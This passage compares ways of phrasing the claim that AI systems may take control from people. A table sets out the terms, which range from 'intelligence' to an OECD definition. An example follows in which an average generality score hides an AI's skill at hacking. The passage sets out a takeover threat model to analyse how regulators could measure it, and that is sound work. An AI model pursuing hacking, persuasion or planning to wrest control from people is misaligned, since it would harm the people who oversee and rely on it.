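| Vocabulary | The claim | What the wording gains | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | AI systems more intelligent than people may take control from them | It is short and covers abilities nobody has thought of | It suggests a humanlike mind and a single scale |
| Capabilities | AI systems that outdo people at hacking, persuasion and planning may take control from them | People can test each ability | It doesn't explain why one system would have all three |
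| Generality | AI systems with a higher average score than people across a stated range of tasks may take control from them | It gives a number | The average can hide the one ability that matters |
| Time horizon | AI systems that can do a year of a skilled person's work may take control from people | People can follow the trend | It doesn't show how a system copes with people who resist it |
| Automation | Companies and governments that automate research, security and management may lose control of them | It names who is responsible | It says little about what the systems would do |
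| OECD | Machine-based systems with implicit objectives may influence their environment in ways that people can't reverse | It needs no theory of minds | It covers spam filters too |

Carlsmith's three properties would make a longer entry because they combine capabilities with planning and an understanding of power. Adams's hardness describes problems, and OpenAI's perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so neither translates the claim.

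Of the proposed terms, "generality" could mislead a regulator most. Suppose people score 60 on each of ten tasks, and a model scores 40 on nine of them and 100 on the tenth, which is breaking into computers. The model's average is 46, so it is less general than people, but it could still be the most dangerous hacker in the world. A regulator who looked at separate "capabilities" would see this immediately. But someone who tests only hacking, persuasion and planning could miss a danger that isn't on the list, such as skill at designing viruses. The word "intelligence" is vague, but it at least reminds people that the list may be incomplete.
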